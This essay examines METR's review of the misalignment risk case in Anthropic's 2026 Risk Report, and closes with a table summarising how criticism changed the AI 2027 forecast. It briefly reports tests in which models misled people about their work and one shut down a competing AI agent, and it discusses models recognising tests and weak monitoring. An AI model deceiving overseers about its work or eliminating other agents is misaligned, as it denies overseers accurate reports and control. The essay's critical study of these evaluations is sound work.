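In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Testing that conclusion required worried reviewers, and METR's staff fit that description better than most. Jurkovic, one of the three who wrote the review, had helped build the *AI 2027* model.

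The case that METR examined is one part of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) and rests on eight numbered claims. Most of them come down to three ideas: the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, they are unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways nobody has noticed, and safeguards would probably stop most attempts to do catastrophic harm.

Anthropic called the risk "very low" in February but raised that rating before METR's review came out. It did so after tests in which models misled people about their work and one shut down a competing AI agent, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). The change therefore reflects what the models did and isn't an effect of the review.

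*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) opens with the terms of the review. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could remove any passage or veto publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but changed none of their conclusions. It is reassuring that the changes were small, because the reviewers were responding to the company under review, whereas small changes of wording are a bad sign when an author is responding to critics.

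Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

The reason matters because it determines how long the conclusion will last. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, that is misaligned enough to try, and that gets past the safeguards. With invented probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50%, the risk is

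0.02 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.2%.

If the next model is far more capable and the first figure rises to 50%, the risk becomes 5%, even though neither its alignment nor the safeguards are worse. Someone who thought good alignment was keeping the risk low would not expect that increase. A reader who remembers only that METR agreed with Anthropic could therefore apply the verdict to later models, for which the reason for it may no longer hold.

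The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Parts of the company's case rely on not having found severe misalignment in its current or earlier models. How reassuring that is depends on how often the tests would find it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If they would catch the problem 90% of the time and find nothing, the chance falls to

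(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1%.

If they would catch it 30% of the time, the same clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%. Anthropic itself listed a related limitation, that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic left some examples out of the published report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good security reasons for withholding such material, but a reviewer should at least say whether it strengthens or weakens the report's conclusions, as METR did.

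Anthropic's veto is a weakness even though the company didn't use it. If Anthropic would have blocked a review that called the risk high, the public would only ever see favourable verdicts, and those verdicts would be weak evidence. Anthropic did allow severe criticism to be published, which is some evidence that it wouldn't have blocked such a review. But a company preparing to sell shares can tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than a finding that its products might cause a catastrophe.

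METR's earlier reviews followed a similar pattern. In a 2025 pilot, METR and Anthropic both revised their documents during the exchange and published their remaining disagreement (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk of sabotage by a newer model but called several of the supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). This repeated agreement could mean that the risk was low for reasons Anthropic hadn't argued well, or that METR was reluctant to reject a conclusion outright. Readers could tell these explanations apart more easily if METR stated before each review what would make it disagree.

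The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) dismisses the reviewer, METR, because of its links to the effective altruism movement and to people close to Anthropic's chief executive, without examining any of its findings. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Its dependence on their goodwill for that access is a reason to look closely at the terms, but not to think that METR was wrong about the limits of Anthropic's evidence.

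The review terms improved the following month. Anthropic shared much more internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR was allowed to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

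Readers saw less of the evidence than the reviewers did. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in a companion report on how fast its research was accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would have helped others to go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on the redacted points, so its motives and record matter more than they would in a dispute over public code.

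### A one-page record

Authors can make these checks easy by publishing a short record beside their conclusion. The example below covers the time-horizon version of the *AI 2027* model with Lifland's settings. An author starting now should add a line, dated before any comments arrive, naming a finding that would overturn the conclusion. The example omits this line because nobody can honestly fill it in afterwards.

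| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | A leading AI company will have a superhuman coder by about August 2027 (median) |
| Probability before criticism | About 55% by the end of 2027 |
| Readers before publication | Hundreds for the scenario as a whole, some of whom saw only parts; being on the list does not imply agreement |
| Main critics after publication | titotal and Peter Johnson, who both chose to take part and received $500 each |
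| What critics could examine | The write-up and the program |
| Control over publication | None; Lifland checked titotal's draft for factual errors |
| Accepted | A bug in the calculation of research speed; weak arguments for ever-faster doublings; an unrepresentative graph |
| Rejected | That ever-faster doublings deserve little weight, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon |
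| Change due to criticism | Median moved to November 2029, with nine months of the delay from titotal's bug; probability by the end of 2027 fell to about 30% |
| Change due to later events | Not included above; in early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the similar automated-coder milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements |
| Still in dispute | Whether people should base important decisions on a model like this |
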